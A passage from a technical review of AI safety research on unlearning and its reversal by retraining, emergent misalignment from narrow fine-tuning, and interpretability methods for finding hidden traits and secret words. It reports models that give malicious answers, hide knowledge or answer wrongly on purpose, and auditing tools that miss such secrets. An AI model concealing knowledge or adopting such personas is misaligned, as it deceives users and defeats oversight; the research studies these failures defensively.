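### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Further training can show what the weights still contain. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes experiments in which fine-tuning an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. So little training could not have taught the model the missing facts, as was also the case with Orgad and colleagues' pruned models.

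A relearning test usually retrains the model on some of the removed material and measures how quickly its performance returns. Fast recovery suggests hidden knowledge only if a model that never had the knowledge learns more slowly. The retraining may also teach the model the answers to the test.

Deeb and Roger deal with the second problem by dividing the removed facts at random into two sets, T and V. They apply unlearning to both, retrain the model only on T, and test it on V. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing T doesn't help anyone guess V. If the model recovers V anyway, the information must have come from its weights. Their measure is

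recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

Suppose V has 100 four-choice questions, the original model answers 80 correctly, and unlearning has removed every fact. The table shows what happens if retraining on T also reveals the answers to 40 of the questions.

| Test questions | Correct answers, unlearned model | Correct answers, original model | Recovery rate |
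|---|---|---|---|
| All independent of T | 25, by guessing | 80 | 31% |
| 40 answered by facts in T | 40 + 15 = 55 | 40 + 48 = 88 | 63% |

The overlap doubles the recovery rate even though the unlearned model had nothing to recover. Complete removal would not give a rate of zero in this example, because guessing alone gives 31%.

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped by subject, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed. They tried unlearning the facts with RMU, with gradient difference (raising the model's loss on the forget set while lowering it on other text), and by training on wrong answers. They then retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157. All the recovery rates for pretrained facts were above 88% when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on what it was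 meant to keep by no more than 5%. In the example, a rate of 88% would mean about 70 correct answers, or roughly 83% of the original model's advantage over guessing.

More aggressive unlearning damaged the model's general knowledge without removing the targeted facts. On the event dates, Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the material the model was meant to retain fell to 25%, but retraining still recovered much of what it was meant to forget.

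As a control, the researchers invented names and birth years and ran the same retraining on a model that had never seen them. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, slightly above chance, but they had chosen the learning rate and stopping point that scored best on the test questions, which raises the result a little. They had no such control for the pretrained facts, because every version of Llama had already learned them. Some of the recovery could therefore come from overlaps they missed, though only a great deal of overlap would explain 88%.

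Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the invented birthdays, then tried to remove them with three unlearning methods. For two of the methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to what guessing would give. Recently learned facts may be easier to erase, so an unlearning method that succeeds on them may still fail on dangerous knowledge from pretraining.

They also checked the test on a model that was certain to contain the facts. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on these birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. A high recovery rate is strong evidence that the facts are present. A low rate does not prove that they are absent, because the test can miss hidden knowledge, for instance if unlearning blocks each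 fact in a different part of the network.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

The surest way to keep certain facts out of a model is never to train it on them. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text about dangerous biology. The filter first flagged documents that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which were about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The strong version removed all flagged documents from both the main training data and the more specialised text used in a final stage. The weak version differed only in the final stage, where it kept flagged documents that a small classifier labelled harmless.

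The term list caught about 98% of the relevant documents in the researchers' tests, but about half of what it flagged was harmless. Even when the classifier reviewed flagged documents in both stages, building and running the filter added less than 1% to training compute.

To reduce the influence of test-taking shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which they presented each answer to the model separately and compared the probabilities it assigned. Guessing scores 25% in both formats.

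| Filter | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Scores fall to about chance when the answers are scored separately, but stay 9 or 10 points above chance on multiple choice. The difference may come from remaining shortcuts or from harmless biology knowledge that helps rule out options. The unfiltered model also had limited knowledge, so these results don't show how well filtering would work in a much more capable model.

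O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of scientific papers the filter was meant to exclude, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this retraining for longer than any model with safeguards added after pretraining. Earlier safeguards of that kind had failed within a few hundred steps at most. Because the papers contain the missing knowledge, any improvement in a filtered model comes at least partly from new learning.

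Training on ordinary Wikipedia text distinguishes more clearly between recovering old knowledge and learning it anew. This training left the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. That safeguard trains a model's activations on harmful text to point away from their original directions. The Wikipedia articles are unlikely to have taught the dangerous biology, so the models with circuit breaking must have kept it in their weights.

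Filtering does not stop a model from using facts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped a filtered model from using the abstract this way, but no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. They point out that people who can find the right paper can also read it, which limits how much the model adds. But a model that reasons well about a supplied paper may still help someone who doesn't understand it.

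Filtering pretraining data seems to suit facts better than tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues note that when other groups filtered out toxic and harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts. They suggest that a model can pick up a tendency such as toxicity without precise information, whereas a scientific fact comes from a small number of documents. Developers must also decide what to exclude before pretraining, so filtering can't repair an existing model.

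### Moving the behaviour and leaving the knowledge behind

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, start from a model that already has the unwanted knowledge and transfer only its behaviour to a new one. They first show that a model's behaviour is a poor guide to what its weights contain. They pretrained a small model on English and Korean, and a second on English alone as an example of a model that doesn't know Korean. They then trained the bilingual model until its predictions on text in both languages almost matched those of the English-only model.

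Lee and colleagues trained a bilingual model to match the predictions of an English-only model. The two then behaved almost identically, but the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A network with random starting weights, trained on the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Both trained networks had learned the same behavior from the same predictions, so the difference in speed must come from their starting weights. A similar experiment with arithmetic, in which multiplication and division were the unwanted skills, gave the same result.

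In practice, developers don't already have a model that lacks the unwanted knowledge. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearning to suppress Korean in the bilingual model, then distilled that model into a randomly initialised student. One of their unlearning methods, MaxEnt, trains the teacher to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens on Korean text. The teacher's loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to 12.4, about what equal probabilities for all of Gemma's 256,000 tokens would give. The distillation data includes Korean text, but the teacher's nearly even predictions give the student very little information about which token should come next.

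In this transfer experiment, the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. Those outputs reflect the teacher's fluent English and its failure in Korean, so the student picks up both. The Korean that remains in the teacher's weights hardly affects its outputs, so most of it does not transfer. Subliminal learning shows that faint traces in a teacher's outputs can sometimes pass on a trait, but this works best when both models start from the same weights, and here the student is trained from scratch.

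Lee and colleagues tested the students with ten learning rates and reported the fastest relearning at each point. The students relearned far more slowly than their teachers, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data, a baseline that many relearning tests lack.

A distilled student learns from its teacher's outputs, so it can pick up any unwanted ability that still shows in them. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher treated with RMU scored 6.8% on the unwanted operations and only 62% on the ones it was meant to keep. With MaxEnt, the scores were 1.3% and 80%. Distillation increased resistance to relearning less for RMU than for MaxEnt.

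### Using a partly randomised student

Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and using the damaged copy as the student. They call this method UNDO. Each weight θ becomes

θ′ = (1 − α) θ + α β N

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the original weight to replace, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of −0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.188. Most of the change comes from shrinking the weight, and UNDO can work without any noise. The undamaged unlearned model then acts as the teacher until the student recovers 95% of its performance on the material to keep.

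A larger α made the student relearn more slowly but also required more distillation. In the language and arithmetic experiments, the student with the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80% as much compute as that retraining. The method also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, because distillation uses unlabelled text.

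These savings have not yet carried over to dangerous knowledge in an ordinary pretrained model. When Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, it slowed the relearning of WMDP material but lowered the MMLU score by an average of 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Raising α would have made the model more resistant, but distillation didn't restore its general knowledge. The original model's MMLU accuracy was 55%. After distillation it was 49% at α = 0.25, 37% at 0.35 and 25% at 0.6, which is no better than guessing.

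Lee and colleagues think they distilled for too short a time. They used 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the number used to pretrain Gemma, and a developer could use far more. Another possible reason is that dangerous biology is harder to suppress in the teacher without side effects, because it shares much more with ordinary biology than Korean does with English.

### Relearning results from 2026

Newer methods seem to delay relearning more often than they prevent it. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) took models that had been through several well-known unlearning methods and retrained them on WMDP's biology material, leaving out the test questions. None of the methods prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough learning rates. Deeb and Roger had found the same with RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning. Testing only one or two settings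 can therefore make a method look much stronger than it is.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that its protection clearly reduces how much knowledge a model recovers during a short period of retraining. Its baseline is negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes the forget texts less probable than they were in the original model. After NPO, Zephyr 7B answered 26% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Retraining on 60 samples from the forget set raised this to 63%, close to the 65.5% that Li and colleagues measured before unlearning. Sixty samples are too few to teach the model that much, so most of the recovery must be hidden knowledge returning. With the paper's added protection, accuracy after the same retraining was 36%. That is still above the 25% expected from guessing, and 60 samples is a milder test than the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues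 used.

Resistance to relearning can also collapse suddenly. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) removes a behaviour instead of knowledge, and includes a version trained to resist relearning. In one model, QwQ, the rate of deception was about 4% after retraining on ten examples and about 85% after 25, so a test that stopped at ten would have suggested the removal was permanent.

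Even a method that passed a long relearning test could fail in other ways. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a method that better resists relearning, but lists jailbreaks and quantisation among the threats it did not test. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, can bring back unlearned knowledge without retraining.

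## Traits and secrets added by narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can add behaviour to a model as well as suppress it, and the added behaviour can go far beyond the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code containing security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to general misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

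Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers in the same areas had no such effect, so the errors caused it rather than the subject matter.

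Emergent misalignment is more than the loss of safety training. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. They also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, and rewarding wrong answers still produced broad misalignment. Reinforcement learning gives the model only a score for each answer, which contains far less information than a written answer, so the model probably didn't learn its new character in detail from the training signal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training draws on a representation the model already has.

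### A direction that works in several fine-tuned models

Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for that representation in the activations. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team took the difference between the mean activations for misaligned and aligned answers in one fine-tuned model. Adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and ablating it from many other misaligned models made them more aligned. This suggests that the different training sets produced a shared mechanism, since a direction specific to one model should have had little effect on the others.

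Transfers like this are easier between models fine-tuned from the same original. Researchers can use one model's direction directly in another, as they can with a base model and its chat version. A transfer between families would need a map, which could lose the concept or introduce it. Models fine-tuned from the same original also start with the same features, and training is likely to strengthen whichever of these lowers the loss most easily, whereas another family might have learned different features. Successful transfer between models with the same original therefore suggests that they come to misbehave through a common mechanism, but it is weak evidence about other families.

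Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether related models also share the components that produce the direction. They fine-tuned the chat version of Qwen2.5 3B separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and found a misalignment direction at layer 23 in each fine-tuned model. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original, and measured how far the activation moved towards that model's misalignment direction.

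Three heads ranked in the top five for all three models. If five heads were picked at random for each model from the 368 candidates, all three sets would have a head in common less than once in a thousand tries. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the original model's and had it write answers. The table gives the share of coherent but misaligned answers. The last column gives the average share when ten random sets of heads from the same layers were replaced instead.

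| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These heads clearly matter, though each figure comes from only nine prompts, with 16 answers per prompt. As in Prakash and colleagues' patching experiment, the heads may only be passing on changes from earlier layers.

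To test whether the three shared heads do the same job in each model, Haseeb and Tahir moved their outputs between the fine-tuned models. They measured the target's preference for a fixed misaligned answer over an aligned one, S, and calculated

recovery = (S with another model's heads − S with the original's heads) / (S with its own heads − S with the original's heads)

A value of 1 means the other model's heads have the same effect as the target's own. The averages ranged from 0.59 (medical heads in the financial model) to 1.19 (sports heads in the medical model).

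The experiment lacks a comparison with harmless fine-tuning. The shared heads are in layers 18 and 21, shortly before the layer where Haseeb and Tahir measured the direction, and heads there might rank highly after almost any training. Haseeb and Tahir trained a fourth model on good medical advice, but used it only to check that replacing the heads barely changed its preferences. Ranking that model's heads in the same way, and moving their outputs into the misaligned models, would show whether the overlap is related to misalignment.

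### Persona features found in the original model

Wang and colleagues instead looked for the concept in the model before fine-tuning. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million entries on activations from GPT-4o's pretraining text, then applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning. They picked the 1,000 entries whose average activation on 44 test prompts rose most after fine-tuning, steered with each one, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving the model coherent.

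The strongest of the ten entries, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text and on jailbreaks that have the model play a character. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The suppression is stronger evidence, because the researchers had chosen the entries for their ability to cause misalignment.

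Their explanation is that pretraining teaches the model many characters, some of them malicious. Such a character would plausibly give bad car advice, so strengthening it lowers the loss on the training examples. The character also has opinions about crime and power, which then appear in answers to other questions. Consistent with this, some reasoning models that Wang and colleagues had rewarded for wrong answers mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

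Fine-tuning probably strengthens a mixture of entries rather than a single persona, because no entry's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any fine-tuned model. Several of the other nine entries concern sarcasm, and different entries produce different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona, for example, increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors.

The toxic persona entry also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model's misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues propose monitoring such entries as an early warning. But an entry can become active without ever affecting behaviour, and the model trained on 5% bad data may never have misbehaved, so the rate of false alarms also needs measuring.

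Using the original model's autoencoder depends on the fine-tuning being brief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might change the activations enough to require a crosscoder. They also acknowledge that they already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for.

Retraining results suggest that the original disposition also survives. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. So few examples could hardly teach good conduct from scratch. After further training, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so general misalignment can largely disappear while more of the habit of writing insecure code remains.

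### Blocking a concept during training

If fine-tuning produces misalignment by strengthening particular directions, blocking those directions during training should reduce the misalignment. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests this. They collect activations on the training data, or on the fine-tuned model's replies to ordinary prompts, and extract candidate directions with an autoencoder or principal component analysis, which finds the main axes of variation. They read texts that activate each candidate and select the directions that represent unwanted concepts, such as crime or violence. They then fine-tune the model while ablating these directions.

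Ablation during training also changes what the earlier layers learn. If u is the ablated direction, with length one, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the ablated activation, the gradient that reaches the earlier layers is

g − (g·u) u

Suppose u is (0, 1) and the loss would fall if the activation moved by (0.3, 0.4). The earlier layers receive only the signal to move it by (0.3, 0). That signal doesn't push them to strengthen the blocked concept at that layer, so training has to fit the examples in some other way.

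On the insecure-code data, blocking directions found by principal component analysis reduced misalignment 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and 6-fold in Mistral Small 24B. Both models still learned to write insecure code. Training on fewer examples left the models much more misaligned at the same level of insecure code. Blocking random directions helped less than blocking the selected ones.

Learning the narrow task therefore doesn't have to cause the broad misbehaviour. The result is also evidence that the chosen directions play a causal role during training, which steering a finished model can't test. But the method doesn't remove the concepts from the model, which could learn to use the same concept through other directions or generalise badly in a way the researchers didn't anticipate. A person also has to recognise the unwanted concepts, which was hard when they resembled wanted ones. In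 one test on grammar questions, the researchers could not separate the direction for subject–verb agreement from the one for pronouns.

### Traces in unrelated text

The subject of a narrow fine-tune can be visible in a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 samples of web text. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference between the two activations for each of the first five tokens:

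δ(j) = average over texts of [h_after(j) − h_before(j)]

The model has hardly any text to respond to at the first few tokens, so a large average difference there must come mostly from a constant shift that fine-tuning adds regardless of the text.

Minder and colleagues used two methods to interpret the shift. They inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever token a vector represents, and they added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the first method produced words such as "culinary". With the second, the model answered a request for a joke with a cake recipe.

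They then gave these results to an automated investigator based on GPT-5, which could also ask each model five questions. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 models. An investigator without the activation results succeeded in 39%, even with 50 questions. The 33 models were 20 trained on false facts, six with emergent misalignment, six with secret words, and a student model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

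One objection is that these training sets are artificial. A model that sees 40,000 documents on one subject can lower its loss by always favouring that subject, whatever the text. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the fine-tuned activation's component along the shift with the original model's. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. It lowered the loss on ordinary web text in two of them, as expected if the shift is a form of overfitting. The third, a small Gemma model, gave an unclear result because fine-tuning had changed its activations more generally.

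Mixing one ordinary document into the training data for every ten on the subject substantially weakened the trace. With equal amounts, the investigator no longer scored above the level for naming the general subject. In Llama 3.2 1B, the mixture also weakened the model's belief in the false facts, so some of the trace had disappeared along with the belief. Concept ablation during training did little to reduce the trace. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

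Success on narrow fine-tunes is therefore weak evidence that the method would find an unwanted trait produced by a developer's full training. Averaging also makes context-dependent traits hard to detect. A trait that moves activations by 10 units on one text in 1,000 shifts the average by only 0.01 units.

### Models trained to answer wrongly

A model can also contain knowledge that its answers contradict. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the addition task, the model learned to accept a sum for Bob when its first digit was one too high. They trained linear probes to recognise correct answers in Alice's prompts and tested the probes on Bob's.

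They scored each probe by its AUC relative to two reference probes. The lower reference had learned Bob's wrong answers, and the upper one had learned the correct answers in Alice's prompts:

share recovered = (AUC of probe − lower AUC) / (upper AUC − lower AUC)

The best method recovered 89% of the gap. When Mallen and colleagues trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%, with an AUC of 0.79 compared with reference values of 0.53 and 0.87. The models evidently represent the correct answer even when they give the wrong one.

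What a probe learns depends partly on which layer it reads. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe trained there can learn to detect either. On Bob's prompts, these probes usually still tracked the truth when they read middle layers, but some that read later layers tracked the model's wrong answer instead. The truth was still present in the later layers. A final-layer probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.87 for Alice's. A probe trained on Alice's prompts could miss this information because its training had not distinguished the truth from the model's output.

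The task in this experiment is easier than detecting real deception, because fine-tuning had taught the models to give correct answers whenever the prompt contained the name Alice. A model that never gave the correct answer in any context might not keep such a clear representation of it.

### Secret words and activation oracles

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to play a version of the game Taboo, in which it gives clues to a secret word but never says it. Neither the training text nor the prompt contains the word, so the model has to infer it from the clues it learns to give. They could recover the word both by unusual prompting and by reading activations, for example with the logit lens. This method applies the model's final matrix to a middle-layer activation to see which tokens score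 highest.

An activation oracle is a more flexible reader. It is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model it was meant to read. To insert an activation v, they add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token, rescaled to the same length:

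h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

The oracle trained on about a million examples, learning to answer questions about a conversation's hidden instructions, to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and to predict the words just before or after the activations it received. All the training activations came from the original model, but Karvonen and colleagues then used the oracle on fine-tuned versions of it.

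On 20 Gemma 2 9B models, each with a different secret word, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. Because 90% of these models' training data was ordinary conversation, they are a harder test than most of Minder and colleagues' models. The oracle also interpreted activation differences for six models trained on equal parts bad advice and chat. It did about as well as Minder and colleagues' method and typically identified the subject of the advice, so mixing in ordinary data doesn't always hide traces of the fine-tuning.

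An oracle can answer correctly without detecting a model's hidden knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. For example, if a model has just described something green that grows on a tree, an oracle could guess the secret word "leaf" from the description.

To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people, gave them only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as a favourite food. Average accuracy for open models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. The fine-tuned models themselves answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people. The oracle was therefore using information beyond the text, but it missed most of what the models could answer. It also guessed when it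 should have expressed uncertainty, because its training had not taught it to do so.

### Oracles that miss a particular word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle read a fine-tuned model worse after training on that model's own activations. They trained versions of Qwen3 8B to each keep one of five words secret (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book), then trained an oracle on activations from each version. The table gives results for models that offered clues and whose fine-tuning data included no ordinary conversation.

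| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word found | Word or close associate found |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

For models trained to refuse questions about the word, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

A likely reason is that the secret word leaves a constant trace in the training activations but is almost never the answer to a training question. Training therefore doesn't reward the oracle for reporting the trace, and may reward it for ignoring the trace. Adding training questions about the secret word for some of the models, then testing the oracle on the others, would show whether this is right. The failure probably doesn't come from a rule against saying the word, because the training details describe each oracle as an adapter on the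 original Qwen3 8B, which had no such rule.

Bersia and Gaintseva also trained a model with two secrets, leaf and moon. An oracle trained on the leaf model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while an oracle trained on the moon model did the reverse. An auditor could therefore recover either word from the same model, depending on which oracle they used.

Linear probes did not show this blind spot. Bersia and Gaintseva pooled activations from all 20 secret-keeping models, which differed in how strictly they kept the secret and how much ordinary conversation they had trained on. Probes identified the secret word almost perfectly across five kinds of prompt, including unrelated requests. But activations from the same 20 models appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could succeed by recognising traces specific to each model, without detecting the meaning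 of the secret word. Leaving all of one model's activations out of training would test whether the probe had learned the word.

A probe inside the oracles that failed could still identify the secret word well above chance, though this may reflect the same kind of recognition. An ablation gives better evidence that the word was still there. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's own fine-tuning only from layers 18 to 23, the probability of the correct word rose. The information had reached the oracle, but training had changed how the middle layers passed it to the output.

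An oracle's failure to report a secret is therefore weak evidence that the model has none. An auditor could first test the oracle on models with known secrets of the same kind, then compare its answers with those of a probe and of a second oracle trained on a different model's activations. Agreement between two oracles trained on the same activations would be weaker evidence, since both could miss the same secrets.
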